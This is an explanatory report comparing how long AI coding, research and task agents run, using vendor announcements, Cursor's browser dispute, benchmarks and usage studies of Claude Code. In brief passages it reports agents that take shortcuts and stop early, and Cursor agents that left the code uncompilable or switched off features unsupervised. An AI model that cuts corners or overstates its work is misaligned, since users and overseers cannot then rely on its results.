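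Codex ran for about 25 hours without interruption, used about 13 million tokens and wrote about 30,000 lines of code. It built a design tool that lets several people edit a design at once, leave comments, restore earlier versions and export their work as code. OpenAI describes the tool as real and testable but "not perfect or production-ready".

Dividing by 25 gives these average rates:

| | Whole run | Per hour | Per minute |
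|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens | 13,000,000 | 520,000 | about 8,700 |
| Lines of code | 30,000 | 1,200 | 20 |

The model seems to have been busy for much of the 25 hours, judging by its token rate. If the agent had spent 24 of those hours waiting for a test to finish, it would have had to process all 13 million tokens in the remaining hour, or about 3,600 a second. That is possible if most of the tokens were input, which models process far faster than output, but it is unlikely for an agent that kept editing and testing.

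It isn't clear whether the 13 million tokens include the conversation that the model rereads at every step. If the conversation averaged 100,000 tokens and every rereading counted, 13 million tokens would cover only 130 steps, or one every eleven or twelve minutes, and each step would have had to produce about 230 lines of code. That seems too few steps for a run with so much testing and repair. So the total probably leaves out most of the text that the model reread from a cache, and can't safely be compared with totals from other products.

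The line rate is even less informative. It doesn't show whether Codex worked steadily or wrote most of the code in the first few hours and then spent a day on repairs. It also doesn't measure quality, since an agent can raise its line count by repeating code. The same calculation gives about 370 lines an hour for Sonnet 4.5's chat application and about 2,900 for Jackson's 52-hour task at Rspack. This doesn't mean the second agent was eight times as productive, because the products, the existing code and probably the counting methods were different.

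OpenAI's test shows that one agent could follow a long specification for a day without new instructions and produce something that partly worked. OpenAI reported a single attempt, with a careful specification and a high reasoning setting, and gave no count of failed attempts, so the test can't show how often an agent would get this result.

### Cursor's browser project

Cursor's experiment was much larger, and its result caused a public dispute. *Scaling long-running autonomous coding*, which Cursor published on 14 January 2026, describes how the company tried to get hundreds of agents to work on one project. Wilson Lin, the engineer in charge, wrote the account.

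Cursor's first version gave all the agents equal status. Each one checked a shared file to see what the others were doing, claimed a task and locked the file while updating it. Agents held the locks for too long or forgot to release them, so twenty agents got only as much done as two or three would have. Cursor then removed the locks, but the agents avoided difficult tasks and made small, safe changes, so work went on for long periods without progress. Despite these problems, both versions could have produced impressively long runs.

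Cursor solved most of these problems by dividing up the roles. Planners explored the code and created tasks, and could start more planners for specific areas. Each worker completed one task without keeping track of the rest of the project. At the end of each cycle, a judge decided whether to continue, and the next cycle began with fresh agents so that they didn't drift from the goal.

To test the system, Cursor told it to build a web browser, called FastRender. The agents ran for close to a week and wrote more than a million lines of code in 1,000 files. Wilson Lin said in an interview that about 2,000 agents were running at the peak, with around 300 on each machine (Willison, 2026). Once the agents had started, nobody could steer them, only stop them.

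Lin's article has a section called "Running for weeks" and concludes that hundreds of agents can work together for that long. The browser run lasted one week, and Lin told Willison that this was close to the longest the system had run. The three-week figure comes from another experiment, in which agents moved Cursor's own code from Solid to React, two frameworks for building user interfaces. Lin doesn't say whether the agents worked continuously. If what Lin told Willison also applies to that experiment, the three weeks must include several runs.

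#### The criticism

Two days after Cursor's article, the pseudonymous blogger embedding-shapes (2026) reported in *Cursor's latest "browser experiment" implied success without evidence* that an attempt to compile the code into a runnable program had failed with 34 errors. The blogger went back through the last 100 recorded changes and couldn't find one version that compiled cleanly. Cursor's automated checks were also failing, and its article offered no version that readers could use to reproduce the screenshots.

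The blogger accepted that Cursor had never explicitly claimed that the browser worked, but complained that phrases such as "meaningful progress", next to a screenshot, gave that impression. The blogger suggested that a fair minimum would be a browser that compiles and can display a trivial web page.

Other critics objected to the phrase "from scratch". On Hacker News, the user nindalf listed existing components that the project used to read web pages, interpret their styles and run JavaScript. Two came from Servo, a human-written browser engine, and nindalf concluded that the agents had mostly called other people's code.

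#### Cursor's reply

Lin replied on the same forum that the project was meant for studying how agents collaborate, and that Cursor had published it because the early results were exciting. Lin said the system could leave the code incomplete for a time, as it had when the article appeared, but that it did "converge". Lin had since added a newer version that fixed the build. Another commenter asked what Lin had done after people failed to compile the code, and who had made certain changes. The answer matters for a claim of autonomy, because a person who repairs the build by hand is doing part of the agents' job.

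Lin conceded that the agents could have written some of the borrowed components themselves and said that work to replace many of them had begun. But Lin rejected the idea that the agents had only joined existing pieces together. They were developing the JavaScript engine, much of the page layout and the system that draws text, among other parts.

The interview with Willison explains both complaints better than the reply did. Cursor deliberately let agents introduce small errors, because requiring every change to compile would have made the agents wait for one another. Lin said that agents fixed the errors within a few changes and that the error rate stayed stable. Users need at least one version without errors, but with hundreds of agents changing the code, every version could contain an error that stops it compiling, even if each error was fixed quickly.

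The agents had also chosen most of the components, since Lin had never specified which parts they should write themselves. One agent added an existing JavaScript engine so that it wouldn't have to wait for the agents writing a new one, and planned to remove it later. A user could have corrected that choice in a minute in a chat, but when nobody can steer a run, a gap in the instructions remains until the run ends.

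By 23 January the browser had passed the blogger's suggested minimum. In a demonstration for Willison it loaded Wikipedia, CNN and its own GitHub page, which were all slow but usable. JavaScript didn't work because an agent had switched it off while others were still building the engine. Goldman (2026) reports in *Cursor used a swarm of AI agents powered by OpenAI* that Michael Truell, Cursor's chief executive, had said the browser "kind of works". Jonas Nelle, an engineer at Cursor, told Goldman it wasn't ready to replace Chrome.

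The critics were right about the version Cursor first published, and right that "from scratch" was an overstatement. The demonstration a week later disproved the stronger claim that the agents had produced nothing that worked. It remains unclear how much people helped between the end of the run and the first clean build.

#### What the scale hides

A million lines in a week is about 6,000 an hour, five times the rate in OpenAI's test. But if 500 agents had worked throughout, each would have added 12 lines an hour, about a hundredth of what OpenAI's single agent wrote. This is partly because a line count leaves out code that agents wrote and later replaced. A browser is also harder to build than a design tool, and the agents spent much of their effort reading code, planning and repairing each other's errors.

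A screenshot in Willison's article shows token use for one group of about 120 agents, which was working on how the browser handles page styles. After almost 46 hours, the group had apparently sent 12.9 billion tokens to the model and received 514 million back, a ratio of about 25 to 1. The total is roughly a thousand times what OpenAI reported for its 25-hour run, although the two companies may count cached text differently.

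Lin believed that the agents were making thousands of changes an hour at their peak. The project's public record contains nearly 30,000 changes, which over a full week comes to fewer than 180 an hour. Unless that record is incomplete, the agents can't have kept up the peak rate for more than about a day.

### When a shorter run is the better result

Anthropic's work on Fermat's Last Theorem shows why a longer run isn't necessarily an achievement. The theorem states that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ for any whole number n greater than 2. Andrew Wiles published a proof in 1995. In 2026 Anthropic twice had agents write a version in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of a proof.

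The first attempt, which Anthropic published in September, took dozens of agents 11 days. Martin and colleagues (2026) explain in *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* that it relied on a specialised mathematics platform called Prove2Me. In the second, 1,000 agents used ordinary programming tools and a shared database. They finished in 28.7 hours, according to *Anthropic заставила 1000 ИИ-агентов самостоятельно восстановить доказательство теоремы Ферма за 28,7 часа* (2026), a Russian account of the experiment. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) rounds this to 30 hours. The new proof was a seventh as long as the first and took a third as many output tokens.

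A lead agent divided the work of proving 60 statements, including the theorem itself, among 999 helpers. After 27 minutes the team had proved only three, so the lead postponed 47 that the helpers considered too hard. It moved almost all the helpers to the remaining ten, which took about 70 minutes. The helpers later began to create and claim smaller tasks without waiting for the lead to assign them.

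The hardest part was the Langlands–Tunnell theorem. One agent had estimated the chance of finishing it at below 1%. The lead eventually assigned about 750 helpers to it, and they split it into 2,418 smaller problems. They completed it after 28.4 hours, and Lean confirmed the whole proof 18 minutes later.

The second team ran for about a ninth as long as the first, so it would rank lower by run length, but its result was better for anyone who wanted the proof. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the second team started with 47 auxiliary results from the earlier work and had far more agents. It finished sooner but may have used more agent time in total. If all 1,000 agents had worked throughout, they would have worked 28,700 agent-hours, compared with 13,200 for 50 agents working for 11 days.

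### Why a record isn't a normal run

A company that publishes its longest run has chosen it from all the runs it has seen. Suppose one run in 10,000 lasts more than 24 hours. A company whose staff start 10,000 runs a week will see about one such run each week. It could truthfully report that its agent has worked for more than 24 hours, even if half of all runs end within a minute. If use grows tenfold, the longest run will probably get longer even if the agent hasn't changed.

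Companies also choose the tasks for these runs. The browser, the design tool and the proof were all large jobs with written success criteria and a way for agents to check their own work. Cursor gave its agents the official web standards and had them compare screenshots with reference images. Most requests are smaller, and many depend on a decision only the user can make, so an agent that finishes in four minutes or stops to ask a sensible question can be working as well as one that sets a 25-hour record.

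The settings also differ. OpenAI recommended medium reasoning for most everyday tasks with GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, but ran its 25-hour test of GPT-5.3-Codex at Extra High. Cursor's browser agents used an amount of computing power that few customers would pay for, and Goldman noted that running swarms of agents like these for days is expensive.

OpenAI's announcement of GPT-5-Codex, the model with the seven-hour record, also shows that a model's longest run is a poor guide to its other runs. OpenAI compared the model with GPT-5 on requests from its own employees. GPT-5-Codex used 93.7% fewer tokens on the 10% of requests that needed the least output, and spent twice as long reasoning, editing and testing on the 10% that needed the most. Such a model could set a new record while its median run became shorter, so measurements of everyday use are needed to determine whether the median rose or fell.

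Run length also depends on how readily a model stops. Lin found that Claude Opus 4.5 tended to stop early and take shortcuts, while GPT-5.2 kept going, which suited an experiment without a user. Lin also said that Cursor's agents "occasionally run for far too long". A harness can make almost any model continue by sending it another prompt, so a long run alone is weak evidence of ability. Bill Chen, an OpenAI engineer who tests the company's models, told Goldman that task length is a very good indicator of intelligence when the system also completes the task coherently and on its own.

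A record shows that a run of that length is possible. At least in that setup, crashes, the model's input limit and the agent's own tendency to stop didn't end it sooner. How much more it shows depends on what outsiders can check. Lean verified the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, so readers don't have to rely on Anthropic's description to judge the result's quality. Anyone could download Cursor's browser, which let people discover first that it didn't compile and later that it could load Wikipedia. OpenAI didn't name a task for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's 24-hour runs, so readers have only the reported duration.

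## How long do deep-research and general task agents run?

The longest runs in coding and mathematics lasted hours or days. Tools that research a question on the web or operate a browser for general office work use the same loop but usually finish in minutes. Google limits the developer version of its research agent to an hour.

### How a deep-research tool works

Google's developer documentation page *Gemini Deep Research agent* outlines the process as plan, search, read, iterate and output. The agent breaks the question into parts and searches for each one. It opens the pages that look useful and uses what it finds to choose the next search. When it judges that it has enough information, it writes a report with links to its sources.

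One task in *DRACO* (2026), a test set that Perplexity adapted from its users' research requests, shows why a single round of searching isn't enough. The agent must analyze factory automation in Saudi Arabia, including the contracts that Siemens and ABB have won in two large development projects there and their estimated values. It has to find the contracts before it can look up their values. If a value isn't public, it must try other sources or report that the figure is missing.

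ChatGPT now proposes a research plan, which the user can edit before the search begins. Google offers developers the same option but leaves it off by default. The research run starts only when the user approves the plan, so the wait for approval doesn't count towards the run's length.

### Advertised times

| Tool | Early figure | Latest figure | Searches or sources |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI deep research | 5 to 30 minutes (February 2025) | None on the help page (November 2026) | Hundreds of sources |
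| Gemini Deep Research | Several minutes, according to a user (February 2025) | Most tasks within 20 minutes, maximum 60, for developers (November 2026) | About 80 searches, or up to about 160 for the Max version |
| Claude Research, advanced mode | Most reports 5 to 15 minutes, maximum 45 (May 2025) | "1-3 minutes" on one help page (June 2026) | Hundreds of sources |
| Perplexity Deep Research | 2 to 4 minutes (February 2025) | About 4 minutes on average in the company's own test (February 2026) | Dozens of searches, hundreds of sources |

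Google launched its deep-research tool in December 2024, and OpenAI and Perplexity followed in February 2025. In *Introducing Perplexity Deep Research*, Willison (2025) wrote that all three did much the same thing and took several minutes. The OpenAI range comes from the company's *Introducing deep research* (2025), and Perplexity's two to four minutes comes from Engadget's *Perplexity has its own ‘Deep Research’ tool now too* (2025). The 45-minute maximum in Anthropic's *Claude can now connect to your world* was the longest of these early figures.

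OpenAI and Anthropic have since become vaguer about run times. OpenAI's current help page, *Deep research in ChatGPT*, gives no duration and recommends search or ordinary chat for urgent answers. Anthropic's *When should I use web search, extended thinking, and Research?* describes research as five or more tool calls over one to three minutes, while its *Use research on Claude* says answers come "in minutes" and gives no maximum. Research on Claude may have become faster, or the shorter figure may describe simple questions, so that figure isn't enough to show that Anthropic has dropped the 45-minute mode.

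Google's figures are the most detailed. A typical query on the standard version, which Google designed for speed, takes about 80 searches and 250,000 input tokens. The Max version may use twice as many searches but 3.6 times as many input tokens, so it seems to read more per search.

Developers can also stop a research agent well before Google would. In *Experiments in Agentic AI for Science* (2026), every run of the Deep Research agent ended after exactly 600 seconds, whatever the size of the job, because it had reached a limit tied to the project's quota. The run times therefore don't show how long the research needed.

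### Measured times

*DRACO* timed several research tools on the same 100 tasks. It also timed two Claude models that had search and code tools but no research mode. The score is the share of weighted grading criteria that a report met.

| System | Average time | Score |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI deep research, o3 | 30 min 8 s | 52.1% |
| OpenAI deep research, o4-mini | 23 min 44 s | 41.9% |
| Gemini Deep Research | 9 min 52 s | 59.0% |
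| Perplexity, using Claude Opus 4.5 | 7 min 40 s | 67.2% |
| Perplexity, using Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 min 5 s | 70.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 with search | 3 min 13 s | 59.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 with search | 2 min 58 s | 46.7% |

OpenAI's o3 version ran slightly longer on average than the maximum OpenAI had advertised for ChatGPT, but the tasks were harder than usual. Perplexity built them from requests whose users had been unhappy with an answer, and widened many to cover more years, companies or countries.

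The slowest tools didn't write the best reports. Three different grading models all ranked Perplexity first, so that result doesn't depend on the grader. But Perplexity was testing its own product and chose the tasks from its own users' requests, which could have favoured it. That is less of a concern for the other rows, where a run of about three minutes (Claude Opus 4.6) matched one of ten minutes (Gemini) and beat one of thirty minutes.

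The same tool can take much longer on some tasks than on others. In *MedProbeBench* (2026), which tests agents on medical guidelines, OpenAI's o4-mini version averaged about six minutes, a quarter of its time in *DRACO*. The medical tasks may have needed less searching, or OpenAI's servers may have been less busy. Ordinary models with web search took between 35 seconds and two minutes on the medical tasks.

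Heavy demand may also explain an early complaint about Perplexity's speed. Blogger uzyn's *Thoughts on Perplexity Deep Research, after 24 hours of heavy use* reported waits of 5 to 20 minutes, several times what Perplexity had advertised.

### Agents that use a browser or a computer

Besides writing reports, ChatGPT agent, Manus, Perplexity Computer and Anthropic's Claude Cowork can work with files or websites to complete other tasks. A typical duration is less informative for these products, since one user may want a form filled in and another may want a spreadsheet compiled from dozens of pages.

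The boundary between general task agents and deep research has also blurred. In July 2025 OpenAI gave ChatGPT agent a visual browser, which let it do broader research than the original deep research tool. *Perplexity’s Labs lets users create reports, apps, and dashboards* reports that Labs, which could build spreadsheets, dashboards and simple web applications, spent 10 minutes or more on a project. Labs took longer than Perplexity's research mode partly because it also had to write and run code.

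Perplexity Computer, which launched in late February 2026, divides work among up to 20 AI models in the cloud. The Daily Pac's *Perplexity Moves Deep Research Into Computer* (2026) reports that Perplexity made deep research part of Computer that June. Perplexity has since begun compacting long Computer conversations in the background, which it says cuts the pauses by 94% (Releasebot's *Perplexity Release Notes*). This suggests some users keep a conversation going for a long time, but one conversation can contain many short runs.

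A scheduled task's run length also differs from its total working time and from how long the task has existed. An agent that spends ten minutes on a news briefing every weekday would do about 43 hours of work in a year, over 260 runs, but no run would last longer than ten minutes. The same distinction applies to always-on agents, which are idle most of the time.

### Why research runs are shorter

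Part of the difference is only in elapsed time, because research divides easily into independent parts that agents can work on at once. *Towards Verifiable Multimodal Deep Research* (2026) describes a system that takes 459 seconds on average when it researches the sections of a report in parallel, and 2.89 times as long, or about 22 minutes, when it researches them one after another. Perplexity lets its agent write code that sends many searches at once and discards irrelevant results before the model reads them, according to The Decoder's *Perplexity's Search as Code lets AI models write their own search pipelines*.

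Even so, 22 minutes is much shorter than 25 hours. Diminishing returns from further reading, the difficulty of checking a report, or users' limited patience could explain the remaining difference.

#### Whether more reading helps

The evidence that longer runs improve results is strongest for deep-research and general task agents. When OpenAI launched deep research, it published a chart showing that the success rate on expert tasks rose with the number of tool calls the agent could make. In later experiments, the gains leveled off.

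*AgentCPM-Report* (2026) forced an agent to expand its report between 0 and 15 times. Scores for comprehensiveness and insight rose by nearly six points, but improvement slowed after about nine expansions. *FS-Researcher* (2026) varied the number of rounds an agent spent collecting material. Going from three rounds to five added about 12 sources, while the next five rounds together added fewer than six. More rounds still improved the reports in every respect except readability, which fell because the agent wrote more densely when it had more material.

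For questions with one short answer, extra searching helps even less. *Diagnosing Search Behavior and Failure Modes in Long-Horizon Search Agents* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested six agents on 830 difficult questions, using a fixed collection of about 100,000 documents. People had already marked which documents contained useful evidence. Depending on the agent, 77% to 94% of searches found no new evidence. The most accurate agent typically made 14 searches per question, and the least accurate made 33.

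Runs that ended in a wrong or missing answer were also 1.9 to 2.9 times as long as successful ones. An agent that can't find the answer keeps looking, so this doesn't show that extra searching causes errors. Even when different agents tried the same question, those that got it right made 14 fewer searches on average, but Liu and colleagues don't conclude from this that the extra searches caused the errors either.

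They estimate that stopping after 20 searches would have kept 86% to 92% of each agent's correct answers. The estimate assumes that an agent would have given the same answer if stopped early, so the true loss could be larger. It also doesn't apply directly to reports. An agent can answer a factual question from one document, but it can keep improving a market analysis by finding more companies and figures. This may be why Google's typical query takes about 80 searches.

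*LifeSearch* (Wang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) found a looser link between effort and quality in 12 research agents. Agents that wrote longer reports tended to score higher, but the scores of two that produced similar amounts of text differed by 6.9 percentage points.

#### Whether the agent can check its work

A coding agent can run tests and keep working until they pass. A research agent can reopen a source to confirm a quotation, but it has no comparable test for whether it missed an important source or weighed the evidence badly. *How Far Are We from Genuinely Useful Deep Research Agents?* (2025) points out that open-ended research has no single definitive answer, and that existing tests of it rely on subjective measures.

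The work needed to grade reports shows how large the gap is. For each *DRACO* task, an expert typically spent 45 to 60 minutes drafting the grading criteria with an AI model's help, and other experts then reviewed them. Wang and colleagues needed more than 4,500 hours of human work for 203 tasks, about 22 hours each. Even when given the criteria, which an agent in ordinary use does not have, the best AI grader they tried agreed with human experts on only 84% of them.

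Better checking might make longer runs worthwhile. *Marco DeepResearch* (2026) argues that extra steps alone let early mistakes accumulate. Its agent checks each candidate answer and can discard a muddled conversation and start again. The paper found that this made better use of a fixed number of steps. Checking also takes time. Using a different model to check the work of the parallel system above lengthened its research stage from under 8 minutes to more than 23.

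Agents also stop too early when nothing makes them continue. *Search Discipline for Long-Horizon Research Agents* (2026) describes agents that look for improvements on an existing result and tend to write their report after one shallow pass. An outside loop, similar to a goal command, made them try more options. In one case, the longer run led back to the original result.

These findings make it plausible that weak checking keeps research runs short, but the evidence is indirect. None of these experiments tested whether research agents would work usefully for a day if they had a check as reliable as a test suite.

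#### How long users will wait

Vendors expect some users to be in a hurry. According to Thomson Reuters' *Run a Deep Research query*, subscribers to its legal research service Westlaw can choose 3, 7 or 10 minutes of agent time and can ask for an email when the report is ready. The longest option adds arguments on both sides and related issues. These options reflect how long Thomson Reuters thinks lawyers will wait, but they don't measure how many would give up after 20 minutes.

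Other evidence suggests that users are willing to wait. uzyn didn't mind waiting longer than promised, and OpenAI notifies users when a report is ready so they can do something else in the meantime. Google Cloud's *Gemini Deep Research 에이전트 사용*, a Korean documentation page, describes a 50% discount for developers who let Google postpone research to quieter hours. Some customers will presumably accept the delay for the lower price.

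*FORCE-Bench* (2026) imposed a 60-second limit on financial research, and scores fell steeply on questions about a company's performance. Without the limit, those questions took about a minute and a half on average, and the slowest tenth took around three minutes or more. These results support allowing agents several minutes, but they don't show whether allowing several hours would help.

### Vendors that shortened their runs

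To reduce costs, OpenAI added a lightweight version of deep research, based on o4-mini, in April 2025. This let it raise the number of reports each user could request. Users who reach their limit for the full version switch to the lightweight one automatically. In *DRACO*, the o4-mini version took 21% less time than the o3 version and scored ten points lower.

When Perplexity replaced Claude Opus 4.5 with Opus 4.6 in its tool, the average run in *DRACO* became 47% shorter and the score rose by three points. Both versions took in just under 800,000 tokens per task, but the newer one wrote 38% fewer output tokens, so the time saved probably came from less writing and faster processing.

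## How long do agents run in everyday use?

In five sets of usage data from 2025 and 2026, the median coding agent run lasted between about 20 seconds and one minute, although the same products can also work for hours. In the datasets that cover such rare long runs, one run in a thousand lasts longer than roughly 40 to 95 minutes, depending on who uses the agent and how run time is measured. Agents that businesses build for other work usually stop within ten steps.

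### Anthropic's study of Claude Code

The best-known figures come from a usage study that Anthropic published in February 2026. The study measured the elapsed time of each Claude Code run, from when the agent started working until it finished, asked a question, or was interrupted by the user.

The run times cover all interactive use of Claude Code, in which a person types requests and can respond to the agent. They exclude agents started by scripts. Anthropic's June follow-up, *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), also excludes these agents but calls such use "a substantial share of activity". Scripted runs could be longer because nobody is waiting for them, though many scripts give an agent only one small job. The February study also examined nearly a million tool calls by agents that other companies had built on Claude, but it couldn't measure how long those agents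 ran because Anthropic can't reliably tell which of the requests belong together.

The median run lasted about 45 seconds, and over the preceding months it stayed between 40 and 55 seconds. Nearly every percentile below the 99th was also fairly stable. But the 99.9th percentile rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026, then fell to about 42 minutes.

Anthropic suggests two reasons for the decline. Claude Code's user base doubled between January and mid-February, and the newcomers may have used it differently. People may also have worked on hobby projects over the holidays before returning to more narrowly defined tasks. Latent Space, an AI newsletter, notes that the figure rebounded with the release of Claude Opus 4.6.

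### How the longest runs can double while the median stays flat

Out of 1,000 runs, half are shorter than the median and only one is longer than the 99.9th percentile. Anthropic found that a typical session has about four prompts, so at that rate a user would see a run that long about once every 250 sessions.

The longest runs have almost no influence on the median. Suppose that 1 run in 200 is a big job and the rest are quick questions. Suppose also that big jobs last 15 minutes on average, and that a share e^(−t/15) of them lasts longer than t minutes. The 99.9th percentile is then the t at which

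0.005 × e^(−t/15) = 0.001,

which is 15 × ln 5, or about 24 minutes. If big jobs become four times as common, making up 1 run in 50, the answer changes to 15 × ln 20, or about 45 minutes. The median hardly moves, because 98% of runs are still quick questions.

In this invented example, the 99.9th percentile nearly doubles even though big jobs take no longer than before. It would rise just as much if big jobs stayed at 1 in 200 and their average length grew to 28 minutes. The median and the 99.9th percentile alone aren't enough to tell whether users gave Claude Code longer jobs or just long jobs more often.

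### Other measurements of run time

Four other datasets can be used to check Anthropic's figures. Jellyfish Research's *AI Agent Autonomy* uses Claude Code activity records from companies up to late April 2026, but doesn't give the total number of runs. Zed, which makes a code editor, publishes data from users who agreed to share it. Its first release covered 2 million sessions and 15.4 million prompts over 90 days, though it breaks down times by model only for Zed's own agent.

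The other two datasets come from universities. *TraceLab* (Zhu, Jacob and colleagues, 2026) recorded 4,265 sessions in which 43 developers used Claude Code and Codex for their daily work. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) collected almost 18,000 sessions from more than 700 public projects whose developers had chosen to log their agents' work. About 69% of those sessions used Claude Code, and the run times below cover only that product.

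| Source | Agent and period | Median | 90th percentile | 99th percentile | 99.9th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude Code, October 2025 to early 2026 | About 45 s | Not in the main text | Not in the main text | Under 25 min, rising to over 45 |
| Jellyfish Research | Claude Code, to April 2026 | 1 min | 8 min or less | 27 min | 94 min |
| Zed | Zed's agent with Claude Sonnet 4.6, March 2026 | 47 to 55 s | 4.9 to 7.1 min | Not given | Not given |
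| Zhu and colleagues | Claude Code and Codex, September 2025 to June 2026 | 38 s | 6.4 min | 44 min | Not given |
| Baumann and colleagues | Claude Code, January to September 2026 | About 20 s | Under 1.5 min | Not given | 55 min |

The medians are close, considering how different the users are, which is good evidence that an ordinary run is short. The frequency of long runs differs much more. Runs of about 44 minutes were roughly ten times as common in TraceLab as in Anthropic's data, probably because TraceLab's users were researchers who build and test computer systems.

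In TraceLab, waiting for tools took up about 60% of total run time. Calls of more than a minute made up only 4% of tool calls but 85% of the time spent on tools, while the median run spent just 0.3 seconds on tools. Averages are therefore misleading, since the average run lasted 4.3 minutes, almost seven times the median.

Jellyfish's 94 minutes also includes idle time. In a small sample of the longest runs, its researchers found one agent that had run for over three hours because it was waiting for automated builds and tests. Another was running a scheduled check every ten minutes and producing nothing. Jellyfish counts run length in whole minutes, with a minimum of one, so when it reports a median of one minute, the true median could be 20 seconds.

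Measuring whole sessions would have given very different results. The average session in TraceLab lasted 8.2 hours, but the agent spent 92% of that time waiting for the user, and the median session was about five minutes.

Run times can also change for reasons unrelated to the task. In Zed's agent, the 90th-percentile run time for Claude Sonnet 4.6 rose from 294 to 425 seconds in the three weeks to 29 March. Zed couldn't tell whether the servers were busier, the model was handling longer conversations, or something else had changed. At that time, the median run took 54.5 seconds with Sonnet and a little over 30 seconds with GPT-5.4.

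### How many steps agents take

Unlike a run's duration, its step count doesn't depend on server speed. In TraceLab the median run had about two steps, in which the model called a tool, then read the result and answered. The average was almost nine because 10% of runs had more than about 20 steps and 1% had more than about 86.

Many runs don't use a tool. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026), OpenAI's study of Codex use, found that 60.3% of exchanges in the week before 11 June called at least one external tool. Most of the rest were probably a single reply.

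The amount of work per prompt also depends on the user. Anthropic analysed about 400,000 interactive Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026 and found an average of about ten actions per prompt, close to TraceLab's average of 10.8 tool calls. Some prompts led to over 100 actions. A model rated how well each user seemed to understand the task, and prompts from novices led to about five actions, compared with about 12 for experts. The gap appeared in every kind of work, so experts' choice of tasks doesn't fully explain it. Experts may get more done per prompt because they give Claude clearer instructions. However, the model rated expertise from the same transcripts, so a productive session may have made its user look more expert.

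#### Agents outside coding

Businesses often build agents to run for only a small number of steps at a time. Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues surveyed agent developers between July and October 2025 for *Measuring Agents in Production* (2025). Of 60 respondents whose agents were in production or a pilot, 68% said their agent takes at most ten steps before a person intervenes, and 47% said fewer than five.

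One reason is that 16 of the 20 teams interviewed had set out the sequence of work in advance. One agent that helps clinicians get insurance approval always looks up the patient's coverage, then reviews whether the treatment is medically necessary, then identifies risks. It can decide how to do each part but can't change the plan. Teams limited the number of steps because problems were complex, the agents' plans were unpredictable and some users needed quick answers. Speed was probably not the main concern for most, since 66% of the 53 people who answered a question about delays could accept waiting minutes or longer for a response.

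These percentages describe how people designed their systems. The survey counts each system once, whether it serves a hundred users or a million, so the percentages don't show that 68% of runs end within ten steps. Pan and colleagues also recruited many respondents through their own professional networks and events at Berkeley, and the survey predates the models of 2026. It is still useful evidence that short runs can be a deliberate choice.

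### Why runs end

Most runs end because the agent has finished and replied. To find out why the others stop, Anthropic had Claude sort the reasons in samples of 500,000 user interruptions and 500,000 completed runs. The table gives the most common reasons as shares of Claude's own pauses and of users' interruptions.

| Why Claude stopped to ask | Share | Why users interrupted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
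| To offer a choice between approaches | 35% | To supply missing technical context or a correction | 32% |
| To get diagnostic information or test results | 21% | Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much | 17% |
| To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% | They had enough help to continue alone | 7% |
| To request missing passwords or access | 12% | They wanted to do the next step themselves | 7% |
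| To get approval before acting | 11% | They changed the requirements | 5% |

Users could avoid some of these stops by providing access in advance or writing a clearer request. Other stops are useful, such as when the user has to choose between two designs.

Claude asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. Users also interrupted more on complex tasks, but Claude's questions increased faster and were more common overall than user interruptions. Anthropic sees this as a sign that Claude has some sense of its own uncertainty, but acknowledges that Claude may ask unnecessary questions or stop at the wrong moments.

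In SWE-chat, Claude Code asked for clarification in only about 3% of runs, while users interrupted 4.5%. Baumann and colleagues note that the 3% is far below Anthropic's figure, but don't resolve the difference. They seem to count uses of a dedicated question tool, which would miss questions Claude asks in an ordinary reply. Their users are also early adopters working on public projects.

Interruptions in SWE-chat often came as the agent moved from planning to acting. The call that ends Claude Code's planning mode was the last tool call in 14.7% of interrupted runs but made up 0.1% of all tool calls. Users apparently read the plan, disagreed and stopped the agent before it changed any code. Many users also objected after a run had finished, so one job can take several short runs. About 46% of prompts corrected or rejected the agent's work or reported that it had failed.

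#### Approval and experience

Experienced users gave Claude Code more freedom but also interrupted it more. People with fewer than 50 sessions approved all actions automatically in roughly 20% of sessions, and those who had reached 750 sessions did so in over 40%. People with about ten sessions interrupted 5% of runs, while more experienced users interrupted around 9%.

Anthropic's explanation is that new users check each action in advance, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. This fits both trends, but the approval figures cover only people who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone with 750 sessions by the time of the study had averaged about five a day. These heavy users may have been more willing to let Claude work alone from the start. Claude Code also required manual approval by default at the time, so some of the change may reflect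 people learning how to change that setting.

People also supervised complex work less closely in agents that other companies had built on Claude. A person was involved in some way in 87% of tool calls on the simplest tasks and 67% on complex ones. Both figures are upper limits, because Claude sometimes identified human involvement where there was none.

### Could agents work for longer than users let them?

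Anthropic concludes that models can handle more autonomy than people give them, which it calls a "deployment overhang." Each of its three pieces of evidence has another possible explanation.

In Anthropic's data, the longest runs grew steadily between October and January, without jumps when new models came out. Anthropic argues that each release should have produced a jump if ability alone determined run length. But users switch to new models gradually, and Anthropic's chart shows a seven-day average, which would smooth out a sudden rise. Jellyfish Research did see a jump with Claude Opus 4.7, whose 99.9th percentile run length went above 150 minutes while people were first trying it, then settled near 90, within the 70 to 100 minute range of Opus 4.6. This suggests that users gave the new model unusually demanding jobs at first, which supports Anthropic's view that user behaviour affects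 run length, but not its finding of steady growth.

Between August and December 2025, Claude Code's success rate on the hardest tasks of Anthropic's own staff doubled, while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. Greater freedom therefore didn't prevent better results. However, Anthropic released better models during those months, so its staff may have intervened less simply because Claude needed less help.

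The third is a comparison with METR's 50% time horizon for Claude Opus 4.5, which was then nearly five hours. The 99.9th percentile in Claude Code was about 42 minutes. But METR measures tasks by how long they take people, so for an agent four times as fast as a person, the gap would be less than twofold instead of sevenfold. A 50% chance of success is also too low for many real jobs, and METR's tests involved no real-world consequences. Anthropic gives most of these caveats and says in a footnote that it doesn't try to reason across the two measures. Yet it writes in the main text that "together they suggest" users give models less latitude than the models can handle.

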